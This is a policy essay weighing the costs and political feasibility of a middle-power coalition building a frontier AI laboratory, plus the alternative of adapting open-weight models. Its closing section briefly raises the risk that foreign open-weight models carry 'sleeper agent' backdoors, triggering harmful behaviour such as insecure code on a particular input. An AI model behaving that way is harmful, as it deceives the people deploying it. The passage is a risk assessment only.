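The paper's projections start from xAI's costs in 2025 and assume that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year and that of a leading cluster 1.9-fold. The paper warns that this method is unreliable, and its notes cite a much higher forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

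A bigger problem is that the final training run is only a small part of what a frontier model costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final training made up 12.3 percent of the spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax, though both had far smaller budgets.

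The last column below applies the highest and lowest of these shares to the Blueprint's projections. It is only a rough guide, partly because developers release several models a year.

| Year | Leading training run (Blueprint) | Leading cluster (Blueprint) | Implied research and development compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5bn | $3bn | $2–5bn |
| 2026 | $1.1bn | $5.7bn | $5–11bn |
| 2027 | $2.8bn | $10.8bn | $12–29bn |
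| 2028 | $6.6bn | $20.6bn | $29–69bn |

Anthropic's actual spending is already at the top of the range for 2026. The company published its accounts in October, before a planned stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, a rate of about $12 billion a year.

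A newcomer might manage with less, because it can copy what has worked for others and skip many failed experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, though its share falls to about 12 percent excluding its video models, and Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

A coalition is also unlikely to be better than its competitors at saving compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that a shortage of chips pushes laboratories to try risky ideas that save compute, as DeepSeek did. But a laboratory with plenty of chips can run more experiments and test whether an idea still works at large scale. Efficiency could reduce the coalition's bill, but is unlikely to bring it close to the price of a training run.

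### Leicht's laboratory

Leicht thinks that middle powers should not normally build frontier models, and that the project makes sense only if the best models bring a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States cannot be trusted to share them. In that case a cheaper model that trails the leaders would not be enough. He offers the plan both to readers who want to carry it out and to those who will take its price as proof that it cannot happen.

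He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join a project that Washington might oppose. Those three could join later, on stricter terms. Other countries could buy guaranteed access to the models but would not get a full vote.

The laboratory would look like an American AI company, the only kind of organisation known to produce frontier models in the West. About seven founders with strong research records would run it, and its staff would work in several cities. Leicht proposes buying companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their people and technology, but not building the project around them, because he thinks top researchers believe these companies have failed.

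Each government would appoint a "czar", a minister or senior official with a small expert team. The czars would warn the laboratory when it was about to cross a political red line and tell their governments when they were obstructing the laboratory, but would have no say in technical work. Separating political oversight from technical work is probably the most useful part of the design, given how long the EU has taken to choose sites for its gigafactories.

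Public treasuries would provide most of the money and own the laboratory in return. If it succeeded, they could sell some of their shares. A member that tried to leave early would lose its investment.

### Leicht's budget

Leicht gives separate estimates for each part of the project.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, in data centres using 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300bn |
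| Payments to households, industries and host regions to keep political support | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Rented chips and converted public supercomputers, until the data centres open | $25bn |
| Electricity, grid connections and power stations | $13bn |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |
| Total | $486–511bn |

He says he is not an expert on chips or data centres. His numbers could be far off, he says, but he expects them to be the right order of magnitude. A few of the numbers are easy to check.

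Part of Leicht's staff budget is too high. He allows $10 billion over four years for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes for each, they would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A further 3,000 employees would cost $40 billion, or more than $3 million per person per year. This pay is high because a public project would have to offer cash to compete with American laboratories, which pay partly in shares that may become very valuable. It would also have to compensate recruits for shares they gave up by leaving.

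Other items look too low. Leicht expects $25 billion to buy roughly half the middle powers' AI sector, but Mistral alone is now valued at about $24 billion. The sites near Paris and in Saudi Arabia have a little over three kilowatts of power per chip, and at that ratio 3 million chips would need more than nine gigawatts. The $10 billion for grids and power stations would cover only a small part of that, since a one-gigawatt solar plant in the UAE costs $6.1 billion.

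The budget also depends on access to American AI coding agents. The laboratory would need them to keep up with its competitors' research, and at first it would have to rent them from those competitors. Leicht hopes that one of them would sell it access before Washington took the project seriously.

He thinks the laboratory could release a frontier model within about two years of its launch if all went well. But his compute target may be too small for that. He bases it on the capacity one major American laboratory was already scheduled to build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI expected to have at least ten in 2027. The coalition would therefore finish its four-year programme with about as much power as each of its main competitors was expected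 to have in the first year. Chips will do more computation per gigawatt by then, but the competitors will be able to buy them too.

Leicht argues that the project would need less compute than an American laboratory because it would have few customers at first. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this would reduce the compute needed by only about a quarter, since serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of future compute. The five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the compute is delivered, while the chips and data centres for Leicht's project would cost $69 billion to $75 billion a year.

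His plan does much better when the standard is parity with China. Even if each of the 3 million chips did only as much work as two and a half H100s, together they would equal 7.5 million H100s, more than two and a half times ChinaTalk's estimate of what China has now. That would be enough to pass the compute part of the capability test today, but the coalition would get the chips over four years, while China kept building.

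### Half a percent of output

Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. The coalition would spend about a sixth as much per year as these four companies, and its whole budget would equal about eight months of their spending.

This comparison makes the project look smaller than it is, because the four companies run online services for billions of people and rent chips to thousands of firms, while the coalition would run one laboratory. OpenAI is a better comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, it has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The project's $125 billion a year is large by comparison, at least for now.

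The coalition could afford the project. The EU produces about $20 trillion a year, and Canada and Australia together produce roughly $4 trillion, so the project would take about half a percent of the members' combined output. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall below 0.4 percent. Leicht compares the total to Germany's past special debt packages and points out that governments spent hundreds of billions protecting their economies from Covid and high energy prices.

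But those were emergencies that voters could see, and most people would regard this project as a gamble on software. It would also need more than forty times the public money the EU has offered for gigafactories.

The spending would probably continue after four years. Leicht writes that reaching the frontier "helps for about three months", after which the laboratory needs a better model. American developers can partly fund that model from sales. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 but made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A new public laboratory would start with almost no customers. Leicht expects governments to become its first buyers and perhaps to push private companies to use its models, which would harm those companies if the models were worse than the American ones.

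### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between the two cost estimates comes from what they include. The Blueprint covers one training run and one cluster, but not salaries. Leicht estimates the cost of a whole organisation over four years, including about $185 billion for things other than compute, such as staff, acquisitions and payments to maintain voters' support.

The estimates for compute are closer than they look. If the Blueprint's trend continued for one more year, leading training runs from 2026 to 2029 would cost about $26 billion in total. Applying the same shares as before gives $115 billion to $275 billion for research and development compute. The top of that range equals the bottom of Leicht's estimate for chips and data centres. The match is partly luck, since his estimate covers hardware that would still have some value after four years, but it suggests that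 $275 billion is not extravagant for a frontier laboratory.

The proposals also differ on what counts as success. Abecassis and colleagues say a partnership that fell short of the frontier could still bring researchers home, build useful data sets and help governments use AI. Leicht thinks a project likely to fall short isn't worth starting as an answer to an American cutoff. He argues that if Washington shares its models, importing them is cheaper, and if it doesn't, a model well behind the frontier won't help much.

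Leicht's last point is too strong. A weaker model under a country's own control would have been quite useful in June 2026, as he argued when he recommended one as a fallback. But a fallback does not make a coalition a third AI power. His budget is the more realistic of the two for that goal, though it may still be too small.

Neither budget pays for independence in chips. The Blueprint says in its notes that "sufficient computing power" in practice means American chips, and that reducing this dependence would take separate investment in chipmaking. It does not estimate what that would cost. Leicht would buy from Nvidia and hope that Nvidia's desire for customers and the coalition's own chokepoints would keep Washington from blocking the sales. A coalition could therefore spend $500 billion and build a frontier model but still fail the independence test.

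### Airbus and CERN

Supporters of a joint laboratory often cite Airbus as proof that European governments can build together what none could build alone. In the late 1960s Europe had several aircraft makers, each too small to compete with the American firms Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany set up Airbus together, and Britain and Spain joined later. The governments provided finance, promised orders and divided up the work. France handled avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail, as Tan and colleagues describe.

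Airbus's first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974, but the company did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. It could survive those decades because airliners change slowly, and a good design can sell for twenty years or more. AI models become outdated much faster, so a laboratory that needed thirty years to catch up would never have a competitive product.

Airbus's division of labour is also hard to copy. Airbus can attach a wing built in Britain to a fuselage built in Germany, but two countries can't each train half of a language model separately and then join the halves. Distributed training splits the computing between sites, but every site still has to work on the same model at the same pace. To get around this, Tan and colleagues would have members train base models jointly and leave national companies to adapt and run them, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

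Supporters of the Airbus comparison don't usually mention that Airbus also depended on an American supplier for one of the most difficult parts. General Electric designed the engines for the first A300s, and Airbus still became a major competitor. The coalition's laboratory would similarly depend on Nvidia. But the US government did not treat European airliners as a threat to its security, and it may well treat a foreign frontier model as one.

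CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other popular precedent. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and their physicists share the accelerators. The first large accelerator started up in 1959. In 1983 CERN physicists discovered the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, and Europe has led the field for much of the time since.

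Like a particle accelerator, a computing cluster is expensive and many researchers can use it. But CERN publishes its results and doesn't have to win customers, whereas frontier AI developers depend on trade secrets, as the Blueprint notes, and need customers to pay for the next model. Tan and colleagues think research consortia of this kind have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. CERN is therefore a better model for sharing costs and access than for running a laboratory that has to compete.

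Brookings contrasts Airbus with a more recent failure, Gaia-X, which was supposed to create a shared European system for data and cloud computing. Airbus had its own balance sheet, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, whereas Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver. After years of meetings and pilot projects, Gaia-X had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The contrast seems to offer the most useful lesson from the precedents, because an AI partnership of many governments could easily fail in the same way.

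### Cheaper plans

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies to Leicht by proposing a coalition that would at first only negotiate. Its members would pool their chokepoints, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and use them to bargain for access to American models. If this worked, they would save $500 billion. If Washington still refused, the coalition could then build Leicht's laboratory, and its members would already have some experience of acting together.

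Taking the risks in this order makes sense, since both plans need a united coalition and the first costs much less. But guywj admits that ASML has given the Netherlands little influence over Washington so far, and it is unclear how much more a group would have. Both plans also rely on threatening to use the same chokepoints, which Leicht's plan needs to protect its chip supply. If the coalition used that threat to win access to models, the United States would have a reason to find other suppliers before the coalition needed the threat again.

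Tan and colleagues would begin with a "Public AI Company" made up of about four existing laboratories. It would first build demand for existing open models and train a frontier model later. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes a small working example, in which computing centres and cloud providers in several countries, including Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia, jointly run a Swiss open model called Apertus. Taylor and Tan think that sharing the training of base models would free up to 70 percent of what members now spend on it for other work. That would avoid a lot of duplication, but most members' budgets are so small that even all of that money would not pay for a frontier laboratory.

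ECFR proposes a looser club whose members would research new methods together and share computing centres. The EU would open its gigafactories to countries such as Britain and Canada in return for a payment and access to their public computing centres. Members could also offer their AI to poorer countries that now choose between American and Chinese systems. The club would be cheap and fairly easy to start, but nobody has begun building the gigafactories.

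The Brookings plan, which concentrates on factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, would do more to address the shortage of customers. Governments in the coalition would commit part of their purchasing to AI from member countries, and Japanese and Korean companies could compete for European contracts on the same terms as European companies. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1 percent would provide about €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for all the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against those contracts, as Airbus could against its launch orders.

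Trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, though Brookings thinks security exceptions leave some room. Countries would get access to the shared technology in return for what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them. Brookings proposes starting with a few governments and companies around Japan's Noetra and letting others join later.

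Brookings still expects its plan to cost several hundred billion dollars, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's. Much of this money would go into machines and services that governments and companies could use even if the coalition never caught up with the best American models, which makes the plan a safer investment than Leicht's laboratory. But the members would continue to rely on American suppliers.

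## Whether a coalition would hold together

Every plan for a joint project assumes that governments will join and stay for years, even if Washington wants them to leave. Several leaders have called for such a coalition, but many of the countries they have in mind already belong to an American one.

### Carney and Macron

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should combine to create a "third path". He said that a country negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness and ends up competing with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. His argument was a general one, and only one sentence of it was about AI, according to the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026). In that sentence, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers",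 the latter being the giant cloud companies.

Carney did not propose a joint AI model. He prefers different coalitions for different issues, and had just formed partnerships with both China and Qatar.

In February 2025, Emmanuel Macron spoke of a "third way" in AI for France and India (Tiwari, *A 'Third Way' in AI Innovation Says French President*). He made a similar appeal in New Delhi a year later. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he called for a "coalition of the independent" that would pool computing power and investment to build an open-source frontier model, according to Boursorama's *Macron appelle à redonner toute sa place à l'ONU* (2026). The Azerbaijani news site Haqqin, in *Макрон бросает вызов Трампу* (2026), lists his intended partners as European states, Canada, India, Brazil, Singapore and countries in Africa and the Gulf.

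By December he was describing the coalition as "independent and democratic" nations. Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté* lists Europe, Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Australia as examples, but not India or any Gulf state. The list may be shorter only because the speech was, but the word "democratic" would exclude the Gulf monarchies, which have the most money to spare.

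The commitments that followed these speeches were much smaller. In November the French presidency published a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It affirms a shared interest in safe and widely available AI, which does not oblige anyone to share chips. In December eight European companies promised to work together. ASML and Mistral will develop computing capacity, and ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens will set up chip design centres, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total.

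The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035. UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) reports that Macron said the projects had no timelines or budgets yet, so the figure is hard to assess. France, Germany and five other EU countries also launched a public-private collaboration, which Hürriyet Daily News describes as a way to foster new European start-ups. None of this brought in money or computing power from Canada, India, Brazil or the Gulf. Macron leaves office in May 2027, and his successor may not care about the idea.

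### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, critical minerals, energy and data centres that AI depends on. It had 24 signatories by its second summit in June 2026, according to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* (2026). Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia joined before the EU did, and describes the aim as coordinating export controls and investment to slow China's progress in advanced chips. The UAE is also a member.

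The Netherlands, home of ASML, does too, though accounts differ on when it joined. Digital Policy Alert's *The United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands* includes it in the December 2025 announcement, while Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026) dates its entry to June 2026.

The EU hesitated for six months before joining Pax Silica, a US-led chip pact. France called the pact colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, and the Commission had just published its plans for technological sovereignty. The member states still authorised the Commission to sign, which it did in the last week of June, less than two weeks after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament held no debate first and that nobody published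 an impact assessment.

Paulic explains in *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* that the Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to regulate as it likes. Members can therefore build a rival laboratory without breaking it. Yurieva thinks the EU will most likely stay in Pax Silica and keep investing in its own AI, but she does not rule out some countries forming a regional alternative.

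In practice, membership in Pax Silica makes a third bloc harder to form. It gives each country its own channel to Washington, and Greece, Finland and a third EU member used theirs early, signing before the EU as a whole had decided. It also commits members politically to reliable supply among partners. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes the American ambassador to the EU, who welcomed the EU with a promise of "less dependence on adversaries". A third bloc would also need to depend less on the United States, and might have to threaten American supplies to do so.

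A non-binding declaration does little to stop these countries from leaving. But they joined because they need American chips, markets and protection, and they would need them just as much if they left.

### China's alternative

China announced the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, with 29 founding members. Yurieva describes it as an intergovernmental body for AI governance and cooperation, so its purpose differs from Pax Silica's. She leaves open whether countries might join both.

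A country that joins the Chinese body could still take part in a third bloc, but membership would not help it build one, since a forum on governance does not supply chips. The body may mainly affect potential customers, such as the poorer countries that ECFR's club of middle powers would try to supply. China can now use the body to court the same governments, and already has good models to offer them.

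### Buying one member

The simplest way for Washington to weaken a coalition would be to make one member a better offer. In Leicht's example, the United States promises Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and in return Britain leaves the project or never joins.

This would cost Washington very little, because American companies would pay for the data centres and own them, and the exemption would only require the government not to block sales. Britain would give up a share in a laboratory that might fail and get a certain benefit within a year or two.

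One departure could cause others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose six countries share a project, and each values a frontier model under its own control at 100 and pays 10 towards it. If the project has a 30 percent chance of success, staying is worth 20 to each country (30 percent of 100, minus 10). Washington offers one country chips and data centres worth 25, and that country leaves. The other five must then pay 12 each, and the chance of success drops to perhaps 20 percent because the project has lost researchers and sites. Staying is now worth only 8, so Washington could win over the next country with an offer about a third as large.

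To keep members from leaving, Leicht proposes that they commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start, in a form they cannot take back. In the example, if each country had already paid its 10, leaving would save nothing, so staying would be worth 30 and members would reject the offer of 25. But this works only while members think the project is likely enough to succeed. If the chance of success then fell to 20 percent for some other reason, such as a failed training run or an election, staying would be worth only 20 and members would accept the same offer.

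Money is also the only one of these resources that a country can easily hand over permanently. A government can take control of a data centre on its soil, and researchers can resign. Spreading the chips over several countries would limit what any one of them could take, but would be somewhat less efficient. Some parliaments may refuse to join because they don't want to give up control of several years' funding, so requiring that commitment would make the coalition more stable but probably smaller.

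### Who would be tempted

Britain is a plausible first target because it already gets much from its alliance with the United States, including early access to frontier models. In September 2025 American technology companies pledged more than £30 billion of investment in Britain, much of it for AI. A British government could tell voters that it had chosen real data centres over a speculative European scheme, and many would agree.

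Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be more reliable, but that may be too optimistic about Canada and Australia. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so Washington could threaten its trade instead of bribing it. Carney's speech suggests that Canadians have become readier to bear such pressure, though it would still hurt them. Australia is counting on American nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS agreement, and no AI laboratory could make up for losing them.

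Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. Washington could let G42's chip approval lapse in April 2027, so it would not need to make the Gulf a new offer.

The EU can also lose the support of individual members. Microsoft and Nscale, a British data-centre company, are building a campus as large as a gigafactory in Sines, Portugal, according to Yurieva. A country with such a site has an interest in good relations with Washington, whatever the Commission decides. Private investors can back American companies without any vote. Yurieva cites figures showing that in 2025 European private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into local AI companies and $6.2 billion into American ones.

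Even France and India, the two countries in Macron's original "third way", compete for the same foreign money. Mint's *India, France turn to leader-level diplomacy to win AI infrastructure bets* reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, welcomed a $48 billion commitment from Amazon, including $21 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure. Macron personally persuaded SoftBank to build data centres in France, as part of a €75 billion programme. Both deals benefit the host country, and neither leader will want to put off such investors with a quarrel over export controls.

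### Three chokepoints

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" that would give a coalition some means of resisting American pressure. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to the project, the members would stop supplying things that American AI companies cannot do without. The threat would target Nvidia as much as the government, because Nvidia would lose its own supply and has influence in the White House.

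In return, he asks the United States only to keep allowing sales that make money for an American company. Officials who expected the project to fail would have little reason to risk their own chip supply over it.

Whether the threat would work depends on which country holds which chokepoint. The shares and times below are rough.

| Chokepoint | Share of the world market | American reach | Time until a cutoff hurts |
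|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines (ASML, Netherlands) | 100% | high: key parts come from California | months without servicing, a year or more without new machines |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips (Japan) | about 90% | low for chemicals, higher for equipment | weeks to months |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | about 80% | high: factories use American tools and software | weeks to months |

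US export rules let Washington forbid a Korean company to sell memory to a particular buyer, but they don't let it force the company to sell to Nvidia. To punish a refusal, Washington would have to withhold something, such as machines, software or spare parts.

Nobody is likely to replace ASML as a supplier of chipmaking machines within a few years. But factories keep their machines for a long time, so a ban on new ones would slow the growth of chip production without reducing what factories make today. Ending maintenance and the supply of spare parts would do damage sooner.

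The United States could respond to a Dutch ban on ASML's exports by blocking the light source parts that ASML develops and builds in San Diego. Without them, ASML could not finish machines for anyone. The ban would also have to target TSMC, because Nvidia's chips come mainly from its factories in Taiwan. TSMC has done the Dutch government no harm, and it makes the chips the coalition itself wants to buy.

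Besides photoresists, Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes around 90 percent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. Factories cannot hold years of photoresist stock because it spoils, and it contains little American technology that Washington could withhold.

Japan has tried something similar before. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened licensing for exports of three chip materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to approve many shipments. The South Korean government paid companies to find other suppliers or make the materials at home, and Japanese producers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three, lost much of their Korean business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. They had not settled the dispute on Japan's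 terms, though a complete ban would have hurt South Korea far more.

Cutting off Korean memory chips is the fastest way to hurt American AI companies. Nvidia cannot finish an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory, and buyers reserve most of the supply long in advance, so there is little spare stock. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths of this memory. The American company Micron makes nearly all the rest and could not replace them quickly.

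South Korea would lose a lot of export income if it carried out this threat. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of its exports in 2024, and Nvidia is the most important buyer of its high-bandwidth memory. Micron, perhaps with American subsidies, would take customers from South Korean firms, and some of those customers would not come back.

Japan and South Korea therefore control the two chokepoints that would take effect soonest, but Leicht himself doubts they would join. His core coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would have ASML, its German optics supplier Zeiss, and raw materials. Canada and Australia mine many critical minerals, but China refines most of the supply of several of them, so withholding ore might hurt America less than a Chinese ban would.

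### Would Washington give way?

China's behaviour in 2025 is the best evidence that such threats can work. After the United States raised tariffs, China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. Some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. By November the two governments had agreed a truce in which the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a new export-control rule for a year.

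A coalition would find this hard to copy, because China has one government and does not rely on the American military for its defence. Washington switched off Fable and Mythos in an evening, while the EU could take months to respond. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to restrict exports in response to economic coercion, but the Commission can take about four months to examine a case, and a qualified majority of member states must then agree.

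China is also better placed than US allies, according to Leicht, because Washington has hesitated to block some chip sales to China for fear of pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Allies have no comparable industry to fall back on, so Washington could decide that cutting them off is safer than cutting off China.

In a dispute over chips, the EU would also risk more than it was trying to protect. It sold more than €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024 alone, while the American AI chips it has said it intends to buy come to at least $40 billion in total. Washington could respond to a ban on lithography machines by raising tariffs on German cars, or by holding back intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. The governments nearest to Russia would probably want to give in first, and Washington would know that.

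Leicht accepts that the shield is a very risky bet, because it would use up most of the coalition's bargaining power on protecting a single project. The shield is also less likely to work as the project's models improve. At first, American officials may think the project harmless and prefer not to disrupt Nvidia's business. Once it produces a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, they have a much stronger reason to cut off its chips and little more to lose by doing so.

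The chokepoints are probably most useful as a deterrent against disruptions to ordinary trade. A threat to withhold Dutch machines or Japanese chemicals could discourage Washington from cutting off chips for European hospitals or banks, since it would gain little by doing so. The same threat is unlikely to protect the chip supply of a laboratory whose stated purpose is to end America's lead.

### Europe, India and the Gulf

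A coalition of the countries on Macron's September list would combine European capital and industry, Indian engineers, and Gulf money and energy. These countries want different things from AI, and they disagree about whom they need independence from.

European governments worry about the United States, China and above all Russia. India still buys Russian weapons and oil, and sees China, with which it has a border dispute, as a greater danger than Russia. The UAE's most urgent problem is Iran, and it needs American interceptors to defend itself. A crisis over Ukraine or in the Gulf would divide the three well before they had to vote on AI issues.

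The potential members' plans for AI also differ. India wants cheap systems in its own languages and to make money running foreign models. Gulf funds want returns and have already invested in the American laboratories that the coalition would compete with. France wants a European frontier developer. A joint laboratory would have to decide where to put its best chips, whose companies get the contracts and which products come first, and members would have good reasons to disagree on each of these decisions.

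Differences between members' political systems would make a coalition harder to hold together, but not impossible. Europeans already buy energy from Gulf monarchies and sell them weapons. In a coalition, though, they would be giving these partners a share in a model that can find weaknesses in software or analyse surveillance data, and would have little say over how a security service in Abu Dhabi used its copy. The EU could insist on safeguards like those in its AI Act, but India would probably find them too strict, and the Emirati government might refuse to let outsiders enforce them.

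Macron's choice of an open-source model avoids the argument over who may use it, but it means anyone could download the model, including countries that paid nothing. India could stay out, accept Washington's offer of chips and data centres, and still get the model on the day of its release. To reward countries that pay, the coalition would have to reserve something for members, such as early access or computing time.

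A narrower coalition, perhaps the EU and Canada with Norway and Switzerland, would have fewer of these quarrels and could agree more easily on rules for using the model. It could also afford Leicht's laboratory. But it would have no Korean memory chips, Japanese chemicals or Gulf electricity to bargain with, and it would need US permission to buy each new generation of chips.

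## Following the leaders with open-weight models

A group of countries could avoid most of these quarrels by not training a frontier model. Its members would download the best open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own machines. They would have to accept being some months behind the leaders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, calls this a "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese ones. A stack is the set of layers, from chips to applications, that an AI service needs.

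### From download to data centre

The first step in following the leaders is to copy the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can take that copy back. But the developer has already decided what text to train the model on and what it should refuse to do. Some licences also limit what users may do with the model.

The second step is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on a small set of examples, such as a country's court rulings or conversations in its language. Local engineers can do this with local data, but most of the model's knowledge still comes from the original training. Saudi Arabia's Humain built its Arabic models on Llama 2, from the American company Meta, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce.

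The third step is to host the model in a domestic data centre, so that users' questions stay in the country. Most of the chips there would be American, as would CUDA, the Nvidia software that most developers use to program them. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips and CANN, an open-source alternative to CUDA, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. A middle power that did the same would risk American penalties.

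One country can do this alone, as Sarvam does in India with its Token Factory. Partners would mainly add customers. Stanford FSI considers a third stack viable only if its members agree on common standards for buying and using AI, so that they can pool their purchasing power. It expects Washington to see such a stack as a challenge and to offer individual members separate deals. Losing a member to such a deal would do less damage to a group using open-weight models than to a joint laboratory, because the remaining members would keep their copies of the models and would not have to cover the departing member's share of $500 billion.

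The third stack avoids the cost of training but not the cost of inference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

### How far behind

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the gap has averaged four months. Both figures use Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, below the 153.5 scored by a Google model released five months earlier.

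Epoch describes the change as a slight widening, but it may be noise. The uncertainty range for a single model is about ten points, wider than the eight-point gap between open and closed models. Epoch also revises its scores. It once put OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 about seven points apart, but its newer table puts them less than three apart.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills and found that the gap was narrowing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it had models attempt 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost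 seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Newer tests are less encouraging. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate cyber index. The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 used 41 real weaknesses in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that its own result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber skills that closed models made in April.

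Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap between open models and the leading models by almost half. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

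A country that uses these models will usually be further behind the frontier than the models were when they were released. Suppose a new open-weight model appears every four months, always four months behind the frontier, and a ministry needs two months to test and adapt it. The ministry would then be six months behind when it starts using each model and ten months behind when it switches to the next one. That lag is tolerable for translating documents, but much less so for defending a power grid against attackers with newer tools.

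### Chinese weights

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, it put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. By this measure, a country that insisted on an American open model instead of Kimi would be another twelve weeks behind. Europeans also have Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in November.

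Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese model that runs on a German server, but the model could still have hidden flaws. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular input triggers harmful behaviour, and notes that nobody can yet detect them reliably. Disconnecting the server from the internet would stop it from sending data to China, but would not stop the model from writing insecure code. This risk is probably acceptable for a hospital's appointment system, but probably not for armies, which are among the users that most need good models.

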